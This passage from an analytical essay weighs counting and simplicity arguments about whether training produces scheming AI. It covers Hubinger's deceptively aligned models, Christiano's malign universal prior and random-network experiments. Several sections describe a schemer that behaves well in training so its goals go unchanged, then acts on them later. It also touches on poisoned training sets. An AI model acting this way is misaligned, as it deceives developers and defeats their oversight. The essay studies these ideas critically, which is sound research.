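None of the three methods is wrong. They all draw from the same set of chords, but each treats something different as equally likely. Spreading the chords' midpoints evenly over the circle's area, for example, puts most of them near the rim, where there is more room, and chords with midpoints there are short. The probability that a random chord is long is therefore undefined until someone specifies how to draw it.

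Indifference alone also doesn't determine how likely schemers are among Carlsmith's four kinds of model, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Spreading probability evenly over individual goals gives schemers nearly all of it. Spreading it over the four kinds gives them a quarter, and spreading it over "schemer" and "non-schemer" gives them half. (Carlsmith's own estimate is also a quarter, but he didn't arrive at it this way.)

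The paradox goes away once a physical procedure for choosing the chords is specified. If someone throws long straws from a distance at a circle on the floor and keeps those that cross it, about half of the chords will be long. Training is also a physical procedure, so the question of how often it produces schemers has a definite answer. That answer can't be worked out from a list of possible goals alone, just as the share of long chords can't be worked out from the circle alone.

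### Whether a network has a goal slot

A defender of the counting argument could try to show that goals are the right things to spread probability over. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains the other facts. If X explains Y, probability is spread evenly over the possibilities for X, and the probabilities for Y are worked out from those. If a network had a "goal slot" and separate, general machinery for achieving whatever was in the slot, the goal would explain the behaviour. Counting goals would then be legitimate even though counting functions isn't, and the addition example would no longer be a fair parallel.

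Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's rule, and they also doubt that training builds networks around a fully general achiever, one that could pursue any goal. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says such an achiever is inefficient because it has to keep information its present goal doesn't need in case another goal does, and it can't take the shortcuts that a specialised system takes. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

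They also doubt that an objective inside a system determines what the whole system pursues. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose *N* plans for an operation, has a classifier estimate the risk of a malpractice suit for each, and carries out the plan with the lowest estimate. The system contains an explicit objective and a search. But raising *N* enormously would probably turn up plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't make the system so ruthless about avoiding lawsuits that it blackmails the management.

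Both points rest on a view they call goal reductionism, which holds that a goal is a convenient summary of behaviour rather than something inside the machine that causes it. In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith objected that explicit goals plainly cause some of what people do. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and can see how the ticket gets him there. He argued that an AI system that plans in that way would have goals in a strong enough sense to worry about.

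I would separate two things here that the exchange runs together.

The counting argument requires a separate slot into which training could place any goal, but the concern about misaligned aims requires only that a system have a stable aim, which it can have without such a slot. A strong chess program, for example, tries to win whatever its internal design. Doubts about the goal slot therefore weaken the counting argument much more than they weaken the concern about misaligned aims.

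### Counting weight settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, first author on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, replied to the essay that the parody counts the wrong things. Many programs can compute the same function, and a count over programs, or over weight settings, has to include them all. If some data points lie on a straight line, for example, there are a vast number of ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere, but there are also many ways to compute the line.

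Counting programs instead of functions reverses the result, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a program has exactly 1,000 bits. If a rule for the line takes 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute the line. If storing the data points takes 600 bits, only 400 are left to determine what happens everywhere else, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ memorising programs in total. Programs that compute the line therefore outnumber memorising programs by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, even though there are far more memorising functions. On this count, networks ought to generalise, and in practice they do.

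Hubinger agreed that a counting argument over functions fails, but said his own arguments for deceptive models had always been about weight settings. Counting weight settings refutes the claim that every counting argument must predict overfitting. It also makes the argument much harder to make, because nobody knows how to count the weight settings that amount to a schemer. When critics pressed him on this, Hubinger said that he reasons with the most realistic stand-in available, such as a weighting that favours small circuits or fast ones. His conclusion therefore depends on how good the stand-in is.

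One commenter on the essay asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by probability. If a biased coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the true probability of heads is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that the number of possibilities should be multiplied by their relative probability. That is correct, but it means that the relative probabilities, which nobody knows, matter as much as the numbers.

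In his reply, Carlsmith defended the hazy argument as a way of reasoning under ignorance. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian, and we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday. It would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese. Then we learn that, on another day, Bob played golf at one of a hundred courses instead of going to one of a thousand cinemas. We have learned something about Bob and golf, but it's not clear that we should change our minds about his dinner. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that someone who knew nothing about deep learning would have been right to give overfitting a substantial probability, and that the absence of overfitting doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

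To conclude that SGD favours non-schemers over schemers, one would have to name a property that SGD favours and show that non-schemers have it and schemers lack it. Behaving the same way on training data and new data does not qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Carlsmith also objected that Belrose and Pope had criticised the principle of indifference without offering a replacement. If one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and there is no other evidence, nearly everyone will spread their suspicion widely, even though the town, unlike a die, was not designed to make each outcome equally likely.

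He is right about the missing property, but the restaurant comparison makes his case look stronger than it is. Restaurants are separate places that can be counted, whereas "ways to become a schemer" have no agreed boundaries, so their number depends on how one draws them. He concedes in the report that the space of goals needs a measure and that "count" is only a loose word for one.

### Are friendly goals rare on every reasonable measure?

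Defenders of the argument have responded to this problem by claiming that the choice of measure hardly matters. In May 2026 a writer on LessWrong used Bertrand's paradox to argue that "the space of goals" is like a map projection. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map, and friendly goals may look rare or common depending on how one reduces a complicated system to a list of aims. A critic replied that there may be no single correct measure, but hardly any candidate gives a large share to minds that value human happiness. The writer called this reply "a counting argument about counting arguments", with the same weakness in how it counts measures.

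As a concrete measure, the critic then considered every possible setting of the weights in a hypothetical language model with a quadrillion layers. Some tiny fraction of these settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishing fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly. Making friendly ones likely would require building a lot of very specific information into the distribution over settings.

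That seems plausible, but training puts a lot of very specific information into the distribution, which is its purpose. The critic, using numbers he said he had made up for illustration, suggested odds of 1 to 10^(9,999) against a random superintelligent network being friendly. Those odds correspond to about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, which is roughly two pages of plain text. A language model's training data run to many terabytes. The size of the odds is therefore no obstacle, provided that some of those data bear on the difference between a friendly system and one that merely performs well.

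The critic more or less agreed. In the same made-up figures, starting from a network trained on human text raised the chance of friendliness to around 20%, and post-training raised it to perhaps 50%. The critic said almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the distribution. The writer accepted that counting gives some evidence, but said it should get less weight the further the counting is from how developers train these systems. By the end they largely agreed about what random weights would do, and disagreed mainly about how much alarm a given amount of ignorance justifies.

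The writer's best example concerns all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these organisms would have legs, and most would be blobs of brain tissue. Yet real animals that intelligent tend to have legs, because evolution favored those that could move around. The example shows that a selection process can make a property common even when few of the possible organisms have it. The writer admitted that this leaves open whether anyone knows how to do the same for friendliness.

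### The comparison with evolution

The favourite evidence on the other side also comes from biology. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving copies of their genes, yet it produced people who want food, sex and company, and who use contraception when they can get it. Sweetness once signalled energy, but people now buy sweeteners that contain almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this comparison, in which a search that selected on a single score produced general intelligence with aims different from that score. The gap was also hard to see in advance, because wanting sex and having children went together until technology separated them.

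This is a case of what the third premise describes, and it involves a mind far more capable than anything in a toy experiment. But it is only one case, and evolution differs from gradient descent in important ways. Evolution adjusts the genome, which in humans holds less than a gigabyte of information. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so most of its wiring must come from growth and learning, which selection influences only indirectly. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, many thousands of times. A child's upbringing may be a closer comparison to training, and children often absorb what their upbringing rewards, though there are exceptions.

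Evolution also had nobody directing it, whereas developers choose the training data, look at the results and train again when they dislike them. Dog breeders did something similar with far cruder tools and produced animals that are mostly fond of people. This precedent is encouraging only for AI systems that cannot work out what their developers' tests are checking for.

Belrose and Pope use the comparison with evolution to argue the opposite. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the theory of natural selection by arguing that selection couldn't produce frogs that aim at flies. If nearly every small black dot a frog sees is a fly, a frog that aims at black dots catches just as many flies, and one can invent any number of other targets that would work as well. Belrose and Pope think Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has a perfectly precise inner target. They argue that evolution only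 had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they were likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a precise target, and that SGD only has to do the same for neural networks.

Whether a frog is after flies or small black dots makes little difference in a pond, where the two usually coincide. The difference matters when someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog, because the frog will snap at that too. Contraception created a similar situation for people by separating sex from reproduction. Two systems that behave alike in familiar situations can behave differently in a new one, even if neither has a precise inner target. Highly capable AI systems would presumably both meet new situations and create them.

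A small experiment that came up in the comments on the essay gives some support to each side. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of to get the coin. When they put the coin in a random place in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, the problem went away, although countless strange rules would have fitted the new data equally well and the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

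### Which version survives

These objections don't affect the orthogonality thesis, which is only that capable systems with alien goals are possible. The strict counting argument fails because it relies on the false assumption that SGD is equally likely to select any individual model. Hubinger's version is based on the right question, which is how much of the parameter space that training favours belongs to systems with the wrong aims, but reasoning alone can't answer it.

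A narrower version of the hazy argument than Carlsmith's wording is still worth taking seriously. If two aims would earn the same score in every situation that training covers, something other than the score must determine which one the system learns. That other factor may favour the aim the developers had in mind, as it did in the coin game once the data varied a little. But no general argument shows that it always will, and success with addition is weak evidence about systems that understand they are in training.

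This falls well short of supporting 25%, and even further short of supporting 0.1%, which is roughly the upper limit Belrose and Pope suggest. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't provide a reason to expect the opposite. Belrose and Pope do sketch a few such reasons. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behavior abruptly in response to a subtle cue. That would be good evidence if the tendency were strong enough, but it doesn't stop any competent language model from reversing its answer when someone inserts the word "not".

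More varied training distinguishes between many aims that would otherwise produce the same behavior in training, as it did for the network that went right instead of fetching the coin. It helps much less against a schemer, which would also behave well in the added situations as long as it loses nothing by pretending.

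## Mathematical arguments that weight programs by length

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Hubinger counted the programs that compute functions instead of the functions themselves, which gives functions with short programs a much larger share. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, generalizes this by giving every program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. A rare kind of program can then outweigh a common one if its programs are short enough.

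### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Take a universal machine *U*, one that can run any program, and write the programs as strings of 0s and 1s. Let ℓ(*p*) be the length of program *p* in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data *x* is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x*:

*K*(*x*) = min { ℓ(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The first million cells of rule 30's centre column look random, but they also have low complexity, because a program that prints them needs little more than the eight-bit rule and the number of steps. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(*n*−20) programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

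No program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But that program would itself be shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity could not be above a billion bits.

Ray Solomonoff proposed the matching rule for prediction in 1964. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces it to two old principles: Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations, and Occam's razor, the preference for simple ones. The universal prior keeps all the programs that fit and weights them by length:

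*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The sum includes each program only up to the bit at which *x* is complete, so that adding unused bits to a program doesn't make it count again. If someone feeds the machine coin flips, the chance that the flips spell out *p* is 2^(−ℓ(*p*)). So *M*(*x*) is the probability that a random program's output begins with *x*. To predict the next bit after *x*, one compares *M* for *x* followed by 0 with *M* for *x* followed by 1.

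Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents weighting programs by length as a change in what we treat as equally likely. If all histories of the world are equally likely, the past is no guide to the future. Prediction becomes possible when we instead treat all strings of code as equally likely, because histories with short programs then turn up far more often than others. Bertrand's paradox involves the same kind of choice about what to treat as equally likely.

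### How well the universal prior predicts

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the data, and a predictor always guesses whichever next bit *M* gives the higher probability. The predictor will make at most 100 mistakes, however long the data go on. The 100-bit program alone contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to *M*(*x*), so *M*(*x*) never falls below that. Each mistake at least halves *M*(*x*), because *M* had given the actual bit a probability of one half or less, and *M*(*x*) can halve only 100 times.

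The general result allows for chance. Let μ be any probability distribution that a program can compute, and let μ generate the data. The sum in *M* effectively contains μ with a weight of about 2^(−*K*(μ)), so *M*(*x*) is at least about 2^(−*K*(μ)) μ(*x*). Taking logarithms gives the regret bound:

log₂ μ(*x*) − log₂ *M*(*x*) ≤ *K*(μ) + a constant

The left side is the regret, the predictor's extra surprise in bits compared with a predictor that knew μ from the start. Solomonoff proved a related bound in 1978. In the form given in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the total squared distance between the two sets of predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the complexity of the true distribution, so the gap between them must shrink towards zero.

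This guarantee holds even though the predictor has no information about μ at the start. But it covers only predictions, so two programs that print the same data satisfy it equally well, even if they work very differently inside.

### The constant that the theorems leave open

All these lengths depend on the machine, or in everyday terms on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

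|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

A machine *U* can run any program for another machine *V* once it has an interpreter for *V*, and the interpreter has a fixed length. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the machine therefore changes the regret bound only by a constant, and Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

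Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates such a constant with an invented language, "python^10", in which programmers must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row. Python's exec command runs whatever text stands in quotation marks after it, so programmers can put an ordinary program in quotation marks and repeat only the letters of "exec". This wrapper takes 44 characters, or 352 bits at eight bits a character, so hardly any program needs to grow by more than that.

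If every program grew by 352 bits, no comparison between programs would change. But a program with a single letter in it doesn't need the wrapper. It can repeat the letter instead, which adds only nine characters, or 72 bits. Two programs of equal length in Python can therefore differ by 280 bits in python^10, and a program that is 20 bits shorter than another in one language can be much longer in the other language. Such a constant hardly matters to someone predicting a million bits, but it can decide which of two hypotheses is favored when they differ by a few bits and the data don't distinguish them.

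Lang raises a complication that I think people overlook when they apply these theorems to AI. Two ways of weighting hypotheses can produce the same predictions, up to a constant factor, and still differ without limit in the weight they give a particular hypothesis. Lang shows this by comparing the usual weights, based on Kolmogorov complexity, with weights based on how often random code yields a hypothesis. The theorems' guarantees are about predictions, but the question about scheming is which program produces them.

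### Why every learner needs a weighting

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why a learner can't avoid these choices by favouring no program or outcome. Suppose a learner has seen some bits and must predict the next one. For every possible sequence in which the next bit is 0, there is another with the same past in which it is 1. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about one and wrong about the other. So if all sequences count equally, every learner is right half the time on average, including one that always bets against the pattern it has seen.

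A learner that does better than chance must therefore treat some sequences as more likely than others, and it will do worse than chance if the actual sequence is one it treated as unlikely. Giving every sequence equal weight also makes an assumption, which is that the past carries no information about the future.

Programs can't all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights must add up to no more than one. Only finitely many can have a weight above any given positive amount, so very long programs must get very little. Carlsmith points out that this makes "shorter programs get more probability" partly an empty claim, since some version of it holds for every weighting of an infinite list. The substantive claims are about which particular programs get more weight in a given system, and how much more.

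### A lead of 20 bits

Let program A be 20 bits shorter than program B. Under the universal prior A starts out 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times likelier. Data *D* then change the odds according to Bayes's rule:

odds of A against B = 2²⁰ × P(*D* | A) / P(*D* | B)

Suppose B assigns a probability of 0.8 to each outcome that occurs, and A assigns it 0.4. Each observation then favours B by a factor of two, which is one bit. After 20 observations the two programs are equally probable, and after 30 B is about a thousand times more probable. If the programs make definite predictions instead, a single wrong prediction rules A out.

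If A and B give every observation the same probability, the observations leave the odds between them unchanged. After a billion such observations, the odds still favor A by 2²⁰ to 1. More data of the same kind won't change that, even if data of another kind would strongly favor B.

A well-behaved schemer and an aligned model behave the same way during training, so which one training produces depends on how the process weights them.

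### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger builds a case for scheming on this in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He assumes that developers have trained a model on such varied situations that it can only score well if it fully understands what they want. The network that ran to the right instead of fetching the coin would not survive such training, because someone would have moved the coin. Three kinds of model would:

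- An internally aligned model has the developers' aim built into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever the developers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, wants something else in the long run and behaves well so that training will leave it alone.

He borrows a comparison from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who imagines God looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he is determined to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he doesn't want to go to hell.

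Which kind training produces depends on its inductive bias, which Hubinger thinks is poorly understood. So he makes the argument twice, under different assumptions about path dependence, the degree to which the result of training depends on the route taken. When researchers trained copies of the language model BERT further on the same data, the resulting versions behaved quite differently on new tasks, which suggests high path dependence. But some networks perform poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm, as if the early part of training hadn't mattered. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

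If path dependence is high, one has to ask how training would get to each kind of model and how much the score improves along the way. Early in training, the model picks up rough stand-ins for the developers' aim, such as "go right". For the model to become internally aligned, gradient descent must perfect these stand-ins before the model understands that it is in training. Hubinger considers this unlikely, because perfecting a stand-in brings smaller and smaller gains while the model still has a lot to learn about the world.

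Once the model has learned how its training works, it contains more information about what the developers want than its proxy goals reflect. Gradient descent can raise the score by connecting that information to the model's behaviour. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the right part of that information, but the pointer is hard to get exactly right, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother but sometimes a farmer. Each such error lowers the model's score until further training corrects it.

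Hubinger thinks scheming avoids this work. Gradient descent only has to extend the model's existing goal into the future, from getting coins in this game to getting coins forever. The model can then work out that it should do what the developers want for now, and its score becomes as good as its understanding allows. After that, the score no longer depends on the goal, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change.

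The weak point is the claim that this change is short and easy. Gradient descent takes small steps, each of which has to lower the error. A goal that reaches only slightly beyond the current game may not give the model enough reason to cooperate with training, in which case the early steps would not lower the error. The order of events also matters. Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone would not produce schemers, because predicting text is a simple aim that a model can acquire early. He was more worried about the complicated aims of later training. But a model that already understands what people mean when this later training starts may quickly find the right pointer.

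**Low path dependence.** If every route leads to much the same place, the final programs can be compared directly. Hubinger divides each into parts:

length of model = length of world model + length of optimiser + length of objective

The world model contains the system's information about the world, and the optimiser finds ways to reach a goal. All three kinds of model must represent the world well and pursue goals effectively, so he takes these two parts to be the same in each. Only the objective differs. An internally aligned model's objective has to spell out the developers' whole aim, while a corrigibly aligned model's objective needs a pointer that picks out that aim correctly. A schemer's objective can be the shortest long-term goal available. If the developers' aim becomes more complicated, the aligned objectives get longer but the schemer's doesn't, so at some point the schemer should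 be the shortest of the three.

According to Hubinger, the extra computation that scheming requires adds to a program's running time but not to its length. A bias towards fast programs would therefore count against schemers, which gives him some hope, but he doubts that developers would want a strong bias towards speed. In an experiment with translation models of different sizes, the smallest models that could fit their training data performed worst on new data. He concludes that good learners favour short programs over fast ones.

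Hubinger describes the problem as some number of "bits underwater". If scheming has a lead of 10 bits, it starts out about a thousand times more likely, and he thinks fairly modest measures might be enough to reverse that. If the lead is 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training altogether. He doesn't claim to know how large the lead is.

### How large the saving is

"Simple" can mean several things in this argument, and Carlsmith complains that discussions often leave the meaning vague. Hubinger means the length of the code if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language chosen, and Carlsmith doubts that the constant can be ignored here. He prefers to ask how many of the network's own parameters an algorithm takes up, because gradient descent has a limited number to work with. In a third usage, "simple" just means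 that a class of models is likely to begin with, which makes "training favours simple models" true by definition and "schemers are simple" a restatement of the counting argument.

Carlsmith then estimates the saving for a model with a trillion parameters. He assumes that the model has at least 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, and that at most 1% of its parameters represent them. One such concept then takes up at most about a million parameters. Even if a schemer could do without it entirely, it would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

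A schemer needs a concept of honesty to pretend to be honest, so the concept is already in its world model. The schemer saves only the extra parameters needed to point to a complicated concept instead of a simple one. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, so a 50-bit label is enough to tell them apart. At one parameter per bit, and if the aligned goal's label is of about average length, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

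Whether Carlsmith's 50-bit saving is negligible depends on the weighting. Under the universal prior, a program 50 bits shorter is 2⁵⁰ times likelier, which would favour scheming by about a million billion to one. The saving is negligible only if gradient descent favours freeing up parameters roughly in proportion to how much doing so improves the score. Carlsmith finds that account of why simplicity matters the most convincing, and he declines to assume that SGD picks models with a probability proportional to their simplicity. I think he and Hubinger really disagree about how much a bit of length changes a program's probability, so they could agree on every program's length and still reach opposite conclusions.

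Differences elsewhere in the program could also cancel a saving of 50 bits, which is about six characters of code. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer's extra reasoning, about why reward is useful and when to stop pretending, may take up parameters as well as time. Hubinger's assumption that everything except the objective has the same length would have to hold to within 50 bits. It also requires networks to have a separate goal slot, which Belrose and Pope doubt they have.

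Carlsmith also objects that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Few people who worry about scheming expect that. And if training keeps simplifying a schemer's goal while the schemer pretends, pretending doesn't protect that goal, so the model loses a main reason to pretend. He adds that Occam's razor may not apply to goals. A bias towards simplicity helps a learner because real patterns tend to be simple, but there is usually no true goal in the world for a simple guess to match.

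He still concludes that schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals, other things equal. That seems right, but it falls well short of showing that this difference in simplicity decides what training produces.

### Whether the universal prior is itself malign

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that even the ideal predictor could fall under the influence of agents with their own aims. Xu's post sets the argument out step by step:

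1. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight under the universal prior. A short program that simulates an entire universe for an immense time counts for more than a slightly longer one that finishes at once.
2. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings could evolve. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. He guesses that its rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading off some cells might take about 16 bytes, and puts the range at 10 to 1,000 bytes.
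3. Those beings may discover that their physics is simple. They could then infer that their universe is among the hypotheses of anyone who uses the universal prior.
4. If they want influence elsewhere, they can look for the places in their universe that a short program would be likely to read, and control what appears there.
5. They write accurate predictions of somebody else's data there, which keeps the program's weight high. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change it to suit themselves.

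The beings' program competes with honest programs. To predict what a certain person will type, an honest program might simulate our universe from the beginning and then pick out that person's keyboard, and specifying the keyboard could take a very long description. The beings can work out for themselves which data are worth predicting, so their program doesn't have to contain that description.

They can also ignore cases that don't matter to them. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion would use a version of the prior that favours theirs, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases gains them a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits. The beings can exploit the dependence on the choice of machine, which is a nuisance in the invariance theorem, by aiming at users whose machine makes the beings' universe especially short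 to describe.

Xu argues that a program which predicts well and then turns malign need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because nobody has to write the turn into the program. The turn follows from the beings' own reasoning, just as Hubinger's schemer works out for itself how to behave.

A more serious difficulty is that the beings can't see the program's output. In the exchange under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic considers a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁸, and the beings have no evidence about which is the real one, however intelligent they are. Christiano replied that they don't have to guess right, because they can write their message in many places at once, from giant clumps of matter to the highest-energy events in their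 universe. An honest program needs an output rule that happens to read one ordinary camera on one planet, which is also improbable, so the beings' message only has to be easier to read than the camera.

Christiano's reply is reasonable, but the outcome then depends on which of two extremely small probabilities is larger, and nobody can calculate either one. An error of a few dozen bits in either would reverse the outcome.

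The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that no program can compute the universal prior. Strictly speaking, beings inside a program therefore can't use it or simulate anyone who does. If the argument is instead about people who use an approximation, its conclusion depends on which approximation they use. Xu also considers whether the beings would rather use their computing power for something else, and whether rival civilisations would cancel each other out. He thinks a single simple universe with sufficiently interested inhabitants could be enough.

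Cole Wyeth used to doubt that this would be an attack at all. He thought that if the best available reasoning suggests we may be in somebody's simulation, we should take the possibility seriously, and so should a predictor. He has since moved somewhat towards Christiano's side, as he reports in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

One remedy is to penalize programs for their running time. Schmidhuber (2002) had already objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't fit the ordinary idea of simplicity, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data. In Xu's description, this "speed prior" adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, so doubling the time adds one bit. The penalty is mild, only about 100 bits for a simulation of 10³⁰ steps, but it may be enough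 to make the program containing the beings less probable than an honest competitor.

### From ideal predictors to gradient descent

Unlike the universal prior, a trained network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before each output. This matters a great deal for Christiano's argument, because the network cannot simulate anything like a universe that runs for billions of years. Xu reports that Christiano nevertheless applies roughly the same argument to neural networks. One reviewer of Xu's post argues that the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations and enough reasoning power to think about who might be simulating whom. But in a network of realistic size, the agent would have to be the network itself or part of it. This is the ordinary worry about scheming, and the argument about simulated universes adds little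 to it.

Hubinger's version is closer to practice, but it needs gradient descent to weight programs by length at least roughly as the universal prior does. For this to hold, according to Lang, random weights in an architecture would have to favour functions with short descriptions, as random code in a universal machine does. Gradient descent would then have to work like Bayes's rule, keeping the functions that fit the data in proportion to their probability under random weights.

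The mathematics alone doesn't establish even the part about random weights. The theorem that people usually cite for it, the Levin bound, limits the probability *P*(*f*) that random weights produce a function *f*:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*K*(*f*) + a constant)

Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound is nearly vacuous, and the device with seven yes/no inputs suggests why. Suppose that all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely. The most complicated ones have a complexity of about 128 bits, so the bound limits their probability to about 2⁻¹²⁸, which is their actual probability. The limit is much higher for simple functions, but their probability can be far below it. The bound is therefore compatible with no simplicity bias at all. Valle Pérez and colleagues did find a strong bias in networks of this kind, but they had to sample random weights and check which functions resulted.

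## Experiments that draw neural networks at random

The second premise of the argument from program space is that training selects a program by its performance. This leaves open which program it selects when many perform equally well. One simple hypothesis is that training is like picking at random from all the weight settings that fit the data, so the probability of getting a particular function is the fraction of those settings that produce it. Researchers can test this by drawing weights at random, keeping the networks that fit the data, and comparing them with trained ones. These experiments measure accuracy on new examples, not the networks' aims, and most use networks that are tiny by today's standards.

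### Networks that can memorise anything

The puzzle behind this work comes from a 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as birds and ships, and gave the photographs random labels. Nothing in a photograph then helps to predict its label, so a network can only memorise each label. Standard networks did this perfectly, and according to Valle Pérez and colleagues, this took them little longer than learning the correct labels. Yet networks of the same kind, trained on the correct labels, classify new photographs well.

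Classical learning theory explains generalisation by limits on what a model can express. A straight line can't pass through every scatter of points, so if one passes close to a hundred points, the pattern is probably real. A network that can fit random labels has no such limit, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to generalise. Zhang and colleagues also showed that the usual precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early, weren't necessary for good results.

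Training can be made to find the bad solutions. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) used an "attack" data set, which adds deliberately mislabelled examples to the genuine ones. Varying the attack moved a standard network's error on new data from a few per cent to nearly 100%. The poisoned networks have the same architecture as the good ones, so they lie in the same parameter space, and the two can't be distinguished by their scores on the genuine training data.

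The 2017 paper conjectured that ordinary training misses the bad solutions because they occupy much less of the space than good ones. The good networks lay in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. But flatness is an unreliable measure, because rescaling a neuron's weights can make a flat region look sharp without changing the function. How often random weights produce each function is a safer measure.

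### From random weights to a limit on errors

Valle Pérez and colleagues made this measurement on the device with seven yes/no inputs. In their fitted curve, the *r*th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the tenth most common appears roughly once in 900 draws. They approximated Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure based on data compression, which gives a low value to a list of 128 answers with many repeated patterns. All the common functions had low values. Measuring complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for a function gave similar results, and drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

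They then used a theorem to turn this bias into a prediction about errors. Let *P*(*U*) be the probability that random weights fit all *m* training examples, and suppose the learner picks at random among the networks that fit. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, its average error ε on new examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/*P*(*U*)) + ln(2*m*/δ)] / (*m* − 1)

Suppose there are 10,000 examples with yes/no labels and δ is 0.05. If the architecture had no bias, random weights would fit the labels with probability 2^(−10,000), and the theorem would limit the error to about 50%, no better than tossing a coin. If the bias raised that probability to e^(−1,000), or about one in 10^434, the limit would fall to 9.6%. A random network would still never fit the data in practice, but the limit would fall because fitting would be vastly more likely than without the bias.

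For several architectures and image collections, the limits calculated this way were fairly close to the errors of trained networks. The calculation assumes, as Valle Pérez and colleagues state, that "stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." This assumption is the lottery hypothesis, which two of these researchers soon helped to test.

### A million trained networks

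In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network up to a million times from different random starting weights. The network had two layers of 1,024 neurons and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones in MNIST, another standard image collection. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. The researchers then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images.

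They treated those 100 answers as the network's function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If all were equally likely, a million runs would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The share of runs that produced a given function *f* estimates *P*_SGD(*f*|*S*), the probability that training on the data *S* leads to *f*.

The probability to compare it with is *P*_B(*f*|*S*), the chance of getting *f* from random weights given that they fit *S*. By Bayes's rule,

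*P*_B(*f*|*S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*)

for every function that fits, where *P*(*f*) is its probability under random weights and *P*(*S*) is the total for all functions that fit.

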